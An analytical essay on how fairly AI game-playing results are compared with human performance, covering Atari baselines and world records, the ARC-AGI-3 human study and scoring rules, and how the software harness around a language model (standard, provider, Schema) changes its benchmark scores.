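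*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard set. The agent got a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which helps in games where points are rare. It also adjusted how much to explore and how far ahead to look for each game. Earlier agents had done extremely well at most games but failed completely at a few. MuZero, for example, had a higher average score than Agent57 but was no better than random play at Venture.

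Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames. The last game, Skiing, took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play.

Skiing was hard to pass partly because the human score was so good. Scores in Skiing are negative. Random play gets about −17,098, the human reference is −4,337, and a perfect run gets −3,272, which is only 108% on the human-normalised scale. In Beam Rider, MuZero scored 27,469%. A score of 100% therefore means nearly perfect play in Skiing but quite weak play in Beam Rider, and an agent that beats the human baseline in all 57 games has met a very different standard in each.

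### World records

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, argued that beating this baseline does not justify a claim of superhuman play. They found that the median world record across 58 Atari games was about 4,400% on the usual scale, whereas Rainbow, one of the best agents of the time, had a median of about 200%.

They then rescaled the scores so that random play counts as 0% and the record as 100%. Suppose random play earns 100 points, the games tester 1,100, the record holder 44,100 and an agent 2,100. The agent scores 200% against the tester but 2,000 / 44,000, or about 4.5%, against the record holder. Rainbow's published results had a median of 4.2% on the new scale, and it beat the record in two games.

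Time limits also affect the comparison. An agent that never dies at Atlantis scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five, with no improvement in its play. People set many of the records over several hours, so Toromanoff and colleagues removed the time limit and stopped a game only after five minutes without reward. Their improved agent then beat four records, but its median score was still only 3.1%.

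World records are a poor standard for ordinary human ability, though. They come from the best of many enthusiasts, who could try as often as they liked, and hardly anyone who owned an Atari would have scored even 10% on this scale. Researchers need the records to show that an agent is better than all humans, but to show that it plays about as well as a person, they need scores from a sample of people rather than from one tester or one record holder.

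A year later, Agent57 reached a median of 1,933% on the usual scale. That is less than half the median record, so it probably still trailed the record holders overall. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues that agents were still far from superhuman, and that a superhuman agent should learn faster than people as well as reach higher final scores.

### Hours of practice

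Early agents looked worst against human players in learning speed. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Brenden Lake and his colleagues compared DQN with a human player on Frostbite, a game about building an igloo against the clock. DQN had 924 hours of play, almost 500 times as much as the human, but got less than 10% of the human's score. A later version of the agent reached about 46% after 231 hours and 19% after 116. After two hours, roughly the practice the human had, it was below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for random play.

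Agents have since learned to play with much less experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) cut the experience needed to pass the baseline on all 57 games from 78 billion frames to 390 million, which is still about 75 days of play per game. Which agent scores higher also depends on how long they train. After a billion frames of Alien, the newer agent averaged 83,683 points and Agent57 averaged 3,094, but after 90 billion frames Agent57 averaged 252,890.

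A fairer test would give people and agents the same amount of play. The survey of AI researchers includes a milestone roughly like this, asking when an agent will beat human novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of play, with no knowledge of the particular game.

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) describes EMPA, an agent that learned 90 Atari-style games within minutes of play, roughly as efficiently as people. EMPA forms theories about what each kind of object in a game does, explores to test them, and plans by simulating the game with its best theory so far.

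EMPA had a lot of help, however. It received a list of the objects on the screen instead of having to find them in the picture, and it wrote its theories in the same sort of game description language in which its designers wrote the games. A critic could say that the designers had given it most of the answer. The designers could reply that people also start with a great deal of knowledge about objects, and that an agent without any is at an unfair disadvantage.

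### What people know before they start

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play. They had people play a simple platform game with ladders, a key and various dangers, then made versions with the same rules but different pictures. When plain coloured blocks replaced the recognisable objects, people took about twice as long to finish. When the researchers also hid which parts of the screen were objects and which objects were alike, the time rose from about 2 minutes in the original game to more than 20. A reinforcement-learning agent, which had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders, was hardly affected by most of the changes.

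Much of the human advantage on Atari probably comes from prior knowledge. Toromanoff and colleagues give the example of River Raid, where the player can shoot a fuel container for points or collect it to keep flying. People already know what fuel is for, but the agents shot the containers and soon died.

ARC-AGI-3 deals with the problem by leaving out ladders, keys and everything else that people recognise from life. But it keeps more basic assumptions, such as that the screen contains objects and that some of them move on purpose. In the experiment by Dubey and colleagues, these mattered even more than knowing what a ladder was. People get them automatically from their eyesight. Language models may have learned a good deal about objects from text and images, but they may still find it hard to pick out an object in a grid of 4,096 numbers. So the games probably put people and models on equal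 terms in knowledge of culture, but they do the same for knowledge of objects only if the model can apply what it knows to the format it receives.

### Reactions, pauses and the difference between performance and competence

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone argues that many comparisons of people and machines treat a difference in performance as a difference in competence. Competence is what a system knows or can do in principle. Performance is what it does on a given occasion, which also depends on things like eyesight, memory and time pressure. For example, a child who can't say "spaghetti" may still know the word. Firestone suggests limiting machines in the ways people are limited, limiting people in the ways machines are, and giving each the version of a task that suits it.

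AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, is an example of the first remedy. An early version beat two professional players in December 2018. DeepMind pointed out that it made fewer actions per minute than they did, but these averages are misleading because professionals make many redundant clicks and the program made none. In battles, it also acted in short bursts that were too fast for any human. DeepMind therefore limited the version described in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it view the map through a camera, as people do. It still ranked above 99.8% of active players. This is much better evidence of good strategy, although a limited program may still aim its clicks more precisely than a person.

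Pausing a game, as the AI GameStore does, is an example of the third remedy, and it helps the models. Whether this is fair depends on what the result is meant to show. The models had far longer to think than the people did, so the scores can't support a claim about which would do better at the game without pauses. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem because its games advance only when the player acts, and people could think for as long as they wanted within the session.

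Firestone's second remedy, limiting people as machines are limited, is less common. In ARC-AGI-3, people see a coloured picture, while models under the standard set-up receive each frame as text. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says that people and models got identical information. This is true in that the text and the picture have the same content, but most people would find it very hard to play from a page of 4,096 numbers.

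The foundation has some evidence that the format isn't what holds models back. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one game Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% under the standard set-up and 97.1% with specially written software, although it received the frames in the same format both times. This shows that the model can handle the format in one game with the right help. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues the opposite, that perception, not planning, governs results on the test. Giving some human testers the numbers instead of the picture would be an easy experiment and would show how much the format hinders people.

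### The people behind the ARC-AGI-3 baseline

ARC-AGI-3 has one of the largest human studies of any AI test. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, of which 135 ended up in the test. (The article that accompanied the release of the data gives 458 people. The paper says that the researchers excluded some low-effort sessions from the analysis, which may or may not explain the difference.)

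The participants were members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes. They received $115 to $140 for coming, plus $5 for each game they solved. Nobody told them the study had anything to do with AI. They got no instructions for the games and had one attempt at each. They were asked to stop each game after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30.

ARC Prize counts only a person's first run, because later runs would measure memory as well as learning. For the preview games in 2025, it had records from people playing online but did not base scores on them, because some players might have practised before logging in.

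About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve all or even most of them. ARC Prize has published the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. Everyone who tried r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 people solved bp35 and 2 of 12 solved sp80. Across the public games, people solved the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

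Two successes out of ten is also a fairly low bar for calling a game easy for humans. If only one person in ten can solve a game, the chance that at least two out of ten random people will solve it is about 26%. A designer who submitted several such games could expect some to pass.

### From the second-best player to the median

The baseline action count has changed since the launch. In March 2026, it was the second-best player's count on each level. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described that version and warned that people and machines weren't being measured on the same scale. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player's count and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%.

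According to ARC Prize, the baseline is now the "upper median" result among people who completed the level. This is the third-best result whether four or five people finish.

Suppose ten people try a level. Five complete it, in 6, 8, 10, 15 and 20 actions, and five give up. The baseline is 10 under the April rule and 8 under the March rule. The table shows the score each person would get as an AI agent, calculated from the squared ratio of action counts.

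| Person | April rule | March rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 actions | 115% | 100% |
| 8 actions | 115% | 100% |
| 10 actions | 100% | 64% |
| 15 actions | 44% | 28% |
| 20 actions | 25% | 16% |
| Five who gave up | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten | 40% | 31% |

A person who needs 15 actions does better than six of the other nine people but scores 44%. The group that supplied the baseline averages 40%.

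This is why OpenAI's estimate of the average tester's score, calculated from the published records, is only 48%. Those records cover the public games, so the fair comparison at the time was with GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% on the same games, not its 7.8% on the harder private ones. The average person would presumably score lower on the private games too.

ARC Prize gives two reasons for the April changes. In at least one level, a blind early choice could rule out the lowest action count, so a very strict baseline partly measured luck. Under the old maximum, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one also couldn't get 100%. The foundation says the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and AI.

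If only two or three people finish a level, the upper median is the second-best player, so the new rule gives the same result as the old one. This happens on the final level of five of the 25 public games, and final levels carry the most weight.

With so few finishers, the baseline is also unreliable. If a sixth person in the example had completed the level in 25 actions, the upper median would have moved from 10 to 15. An agent that needed 15 actions would then have scored 100% instead of 44%.

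### The critics' case and ARC Prize's reasons

Critics of the launch objected mainly to the headline that humans score 100% and AI less than 1%. The human figure means that at least two people in about ten solved each game, while the AI figure is a squared measure of efficiency. If ARC Prize had scored people the same way as models, the human figure would have been closer to 48%. Critics also complained that the baseline leaves out everyone who failed, and that squaring penalizes agents only slightly slower than the baseline.

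ARC Prize can answer most of these objections by pointing to the test's purpose. Its standard for general intelligence is how efficiently humans learn, so the test needs to establish whether untrained people can solve a game and how many moves they need when they do. Someone who gives up has no action count to compare. The squaring is meant to penalise blind trial and error. The participants weren't selected for skill at puzzles, so the baseline isn't an expert standard like the Atari records.

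These are good reasons to use the baseline as a target, but they don't justify describing it as a typical human's score. The difference hardly mattered in March, when the models scored far below both the average tester's 48% and the baseline of 100%, but it has become more important as models have improved. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, well below the baseline but above the average tester, even though Astra played the harder games.

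The average of 48% may understate what people can do. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, though participants had at least 20 minutes. Many people evidently stopped because they were bored or stuck, or because they hoped to earn $5 sooner by switching games. In Firestone's terms, some of them may have had the competence to solve a game they abandoned. Models don't get bored like this, but the foundation limits their actions. A slow model can therefore also fail at a game it would eventually have solved.

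Action counts on completed levels can mislead in the other direction. The agent in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* completed 143 of the 183 public levels in one run, and on a typical completed level it used 23% fewer actions than the human baseline. Its overall score was only 59.4%, mostly because of the levels it didn't complete. Calling the agent more efficient than people would therefore be accurate only for the levels it completed. This problem applies much less to Astra's result of beating the baseline on 96% of levels, because Astra completed almost every level in that run.

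Astra's software preserved its reasoning from one move to the next in that run, but ARC Prize notes that the human testers didn't even have a scratch pad. People can remember their own reasoning, but not word for word over hundreds of moves. Letting some of the testers take notes would show whether this difference in equipment matters.

### What a fair comparison would report

*Leveling the Playing Field* lists six ways a contest between people and machines can be unfair: what each side perceives, how it acts, how much past experience it has, what it knows about the game, how much computing it can do, and how much common sense the game assumes. No contest could be equal in all six, so the practical advice is to report which ones are unequal.

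Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines for AI tests in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*. They recommend that researchers decide which population the baseline should represent, recruit enough people from it, give people and models the same items and comparable instructions, and report the uncertainty in both sets of scores. By these standards, the Atari baseline is very weak. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline is much better, but it included only people who could spend 90 minutes at a testing centre in one city, and ten participants per game is too few for a precise baseline.

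For agents that train on the game itself, Toromanoff and colleagues add that researchers should report scores after fixed amounts of practice, averaged over 100 consecutive plays, so that nobody can choose the best point in training. Badia and colleagues reported the agent's highest average on each game during training, an option the human tester did not have. Toromanoff and colleagues also have the console randomly repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

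The most useful change would be to report an agent's rank among the people who took the test. In the example with ten people, an agent that needs 15 actions would have done better than six of them, as well as one and worse than three. A rank is easier to understand than 44%, includes the people who failed, and can't be changed much by one unusual person. A second figure could give the share of games solved by the agent and by the average person, and a third could compare their action counts on the levels both completed. For Atari, the equivalent would be a curve showing scores after 20 minutes, two hours and 40 days of play, with several novices, several practised players and the world record marked on it.

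Anyone can calculate such rankings for the public ARC-AGI-3 games, because ARC Prize has released all 342 human attempts. It hasn't released the human attempts at the private games, since they would reveal the games, but it could publish the distribution of people's scores without revealing any moves.

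## Whether the score belongs to the model or to the software around it

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when ARC Prize tested it, and 38.3% when OpenAI tested the same model with different software connecting it to the games. This software, called a harness, gives a model its observations, stores its notes and history, and passes on its actions. No language model can play a game without one, so the score always depends on both the model and the harness. Researchers disagree about how much help a harness should be allowed to give.

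### What a harness does during a game

A language model takes in text or images and puts out text. It keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the harness has to supply whatever the model needs to know. A typical turn goes like this:

1. The harness takes the current screen and puts it into a form the model can read. It may send a screenshot, write out the colour of every cell, or list the objects and their positions.
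2. It adds a record of earlier screens and moves, or as much of that record as will fit.
3. It adds any notes that the model has saved.
4. It sends all this to the model. Some harnesses also let the model run code before it answers, for example to search for a route.
5. It finds the chosen action in the model's reply, sends it to the game and records what happens.

A harness can do part of the player's work at any of these steps. If it lists the objects on the screen, the model doesn't have to recognise them. A harness can also make a game harder by leaving out something the model needs.

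*ARC-AGI-3* describes the benchmark's minimal standard harness, which gives the model no tools. The model is told that its whole reply will reappear on the next turn, so any notes have to go in that reply.

### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they reply. The standard harness kept Sol's replies but discarded this reasoning after every move. Suppose the model works out on move 12 that a yellow bar shows its remaining fuel, but replies only "move left". On move 13 it can see that it moved left, but it has to work out again what the bar means. When OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning, Sol spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies.

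In the second change, OpenAI replaced the deletion of old messages in long games with compaction, which summarises the older material so that the model can continue from the summary. The standard harness deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 full grids, and in a long game the model could no longer see the early levels, which teach the basic rules.

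Together, the changes roughly tripled the score and cut the amount of text the model produced to about a sixth. OpenAI gives no separate score for each change, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with the 30.2% Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier. But Opus 5 was scored on the semi-private games, which are harder. Sol had scored only 7.8% on those under the standard harness, so the two figures don't show which model was better. The official comparison may also have been unfair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had.

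### The standard and provider scores

In September ARC Prize began reporting two scores for each model where it could, one from the standard harness and one from what it calls the Provider Adapter. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations, using features the developer designed for that model. The table gives ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

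| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider score | Standard cost | Provider cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The choice of harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra did far better with reasoning turned off under the provider harness than at maximum effort under the standard one. With reasoning off, Astra presumably had no hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of its 61.5-point gain must have come from something else, such as a fuller record of the game.

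The provider runs also used 49% fewer tokens when both harnesses solved the same game at the same level of effort, so more computation can't explain their higher scores.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in two months.

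The gap persisted in the autumn. Faisal gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize lists Fable's 97.7% without naming the harness; this is presumably the provider score.

| Model | Standard | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads under one harness and Astra under the other. Astra can evidently learn all of these games, but it does worse when it has to preserve what it learns in its own visible notes. The standard score therefore partly measures how well a model takes notes. An agent on a long task may need that skill, but it isn't the same as the ability to work out an unfamiliar game. The provider scores, however, are now too close to 100% to distinguish the best models.

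### Schema

Retained reasoning and compaction help a model remember. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, went further and built a harness that organises how the model learns. The model writes its understanding of the game as a program that predicts what each action will do, and then works in four steps:

1. It writes or revises the program.
2. The harness replays every move so far and reports any that the program gets wrong.
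3. The model picks a target, and the harness searches inside the program for a series of actions that reaches it. This uses no moves in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. If the screen differs from the prediction, it cancels the rest of the plan and shows the model what happened.

In one level of ls20, the program predicted that a key would stay orange, but the key turned blue. The program explained 138 of the 139 moves so far. The model added a rule about colour, checked that the new version explained all 139, and had the harness search for a solution. The search went through 795 distinct positions and found a plan of 15 actions.

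Zeng and colleagues tested models on the 25 public games with three kinds of harness: the standard one, Schema, and the model developers' own coding tools (Claude Code and Codex), which let a model keep notes and run code. With the standard harness, the models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%.

| Model | Coding tool | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
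| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |

Opus 4.8, the weakest of these models, scored much higher with Schema than the strongest did with a coding tool. The model still mattered, since Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 13 points apart when both used Schema.

An earlier announcement of Schema reported a similar figure, about 99%. That figure was less informative about any one model because Zeng and colleagues had used a second model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score. The later paper reports each model separately.

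Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones help. They used Opus 4.8 and the ten public games that took people the most actions.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| Without replaying past moves to check the program | 62.3% |
| Without the planning tools | 59.2% |
| With notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

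Ten games are too few to rank the middle three with much confidence. The largest loss came from letting the agent continue after a failed prediction. In one level, it assumed it could use a refuelling station twice, carried on for 42 actions after the first sign that something was wrong, and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction had failed.

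All these results are for public games. The three models' training data ends before the games came out in March 2026, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them, but Schema's designers could study the games as much as they liked.

Schema also works on other tests, which makes it less likely that its designers just built in solutions to ARC-AGI-3. On the 21 public games of DiG-bench, where the player has to discover the rules of text games, it raised GPT-6 Astra's wins from 11 to 19 at medium effort and from 19 to 21 at maximum effort. The gain at maximum effort is smaller partly because there were only 21 games to win, but it may also mean that a model benefits less from its harness when it reasons for longer. In MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms, Astra had found 30 gems with Schema after 20,673 actions, compared with 23 in Codex.

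### Harnesses built around particular games

ARC Prize's own experiment gave less encouraging results. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three of the public games, then tried these harnesses on the rest. One harness, built at Duke University, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that success with such a harness on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

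The example doesn't fully support that conclusion. The three games the researchers had worked with did not include tr87 or bp35, so the harness did carry over to one unfamiliar game and failed on another. Later, Fable 5 and Sol at maximum effort completed all 25 public games with Schema, including bp35. The zero may reflect the limits of Opus 4.6 as much as those of the harness. The experiment does show that one game can give a very misleading idea of how much a harness helps.

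Pokémon has caused similar confusion. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three gym leaders, the game's main opponents, in Pokémon Red. Claude was given the screen, some stored notes and commands for pressing buttons. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical Pokémon Blue that May, but its harness also supplied map information from the game's memory and had helper agents for finding long routes and solving boulder puzzles. The independent engineer who ran it kept changing the harness during the run. Gemini got much further, but these runs can't show how far either model would have got with the other's harness.

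When GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, its harness relied on vision alone, according to OpenAI. This is better evidence about the model, because Sol had to work out the map from the screen. The run still doesn't test whether Sol can learn an unfamiliar game, since people have been writing guides to Pokémon for decades.

### What ARC Prize and OpenAI each want to measure

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a system handles a problem nobody prepared it for, so it doesn't want an engineer's ingenuity to count towards the score. Its human testers had no training or tools, and it thinks a truly general system should also manage without help designed for the task.

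OpenAI argues that a test should use a model the way people use it. It trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex both preserve that reasoning. A harness that deletes that reasoning handicaps the models that depend on it more, even though it treats every model alike. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument, since it ends by recommending its own interface to customers, but the jump from 13.3% to 38.3% supports the argument.

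The two positions are closer than they appear, because ARC Prize objects mainly to preparation for its own test, and neither of OpenAI's settings was specific to ARC-AGI-3. François Chollet accepted this in July. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general-purpose settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when different companies' models use different settings, but considered this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

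Chollet's rule depends on why somebody built a feature. This is more useful than asking whether the feature sits inside or outside the model, because that boundary keeps moving. Step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outsiders applied to language models, and developers later trained models to do it by themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted in the spring that the best general ideas from harnesses would move into companies' products in the same way.

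The rule is harder to apply to Schema. Its method of writing a program and checking it against experience is general, and the same harness works on three quite different tests. But Schema's designers knew ARC-AGI-3 well and first announced it with results on those games. A company could also develop a setting with ARC-AGI-3 in mind and offer it to all its customers, and outsiders might never find out.

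### How to separate the model from the harness

A useful experiment would be to run several models in several harnesses on games that are new to both the models and the harness designers. The designers would have to submit their finished harnesses before seeing the games. Suppose model A scores 20% in a simple harness and 60% in an elaborate one, while model B scores 40% and 80%. The elaborate harness adds 40 points to each model's score, and B leads by 20 points in both harnesses. If A instead scores 90% in the elaborate harness, A is better in that harness and B is better in the simple one, so a score attributed to the model alone would be misleading.

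ARC Prize could begin by running Schema on the semi-private games. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition with 72.56% on private games, which is some evidence that a system built for ARC-AGI-3 can work on games its designers haven't seen. Somebody would need to run the same model on the same games in the standard harness to find out how much of that score came from Tufa Labs' harness.

Testers should also remove parts of a harness one at a time, as Zeng and colleagues did. For OpenAI's two settings, this would take four sets of runs: one with neither setting, one with each alone, and one with both. Testers can also put a much weaker model into the same harness. If it does almost as well as the strong one, the harness accounts for most of the score.

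Until such results exist, reporting both scores is better than choosing one. The standard score is more useful for comparing how models cope with the same limited help, and the provider score is more useful for choosing a product. Each score should be reported with its cost, because a harness can raise a score by using far more computation. Schema doesn't seem to raise its scores this way, at least on the other two tests. Its token cost on MazeBench was similar to Codex's when each had found 23 gems, and on DiG-bench it cost about $3.40 per completed level, compared with $4.00 for the basic harness.
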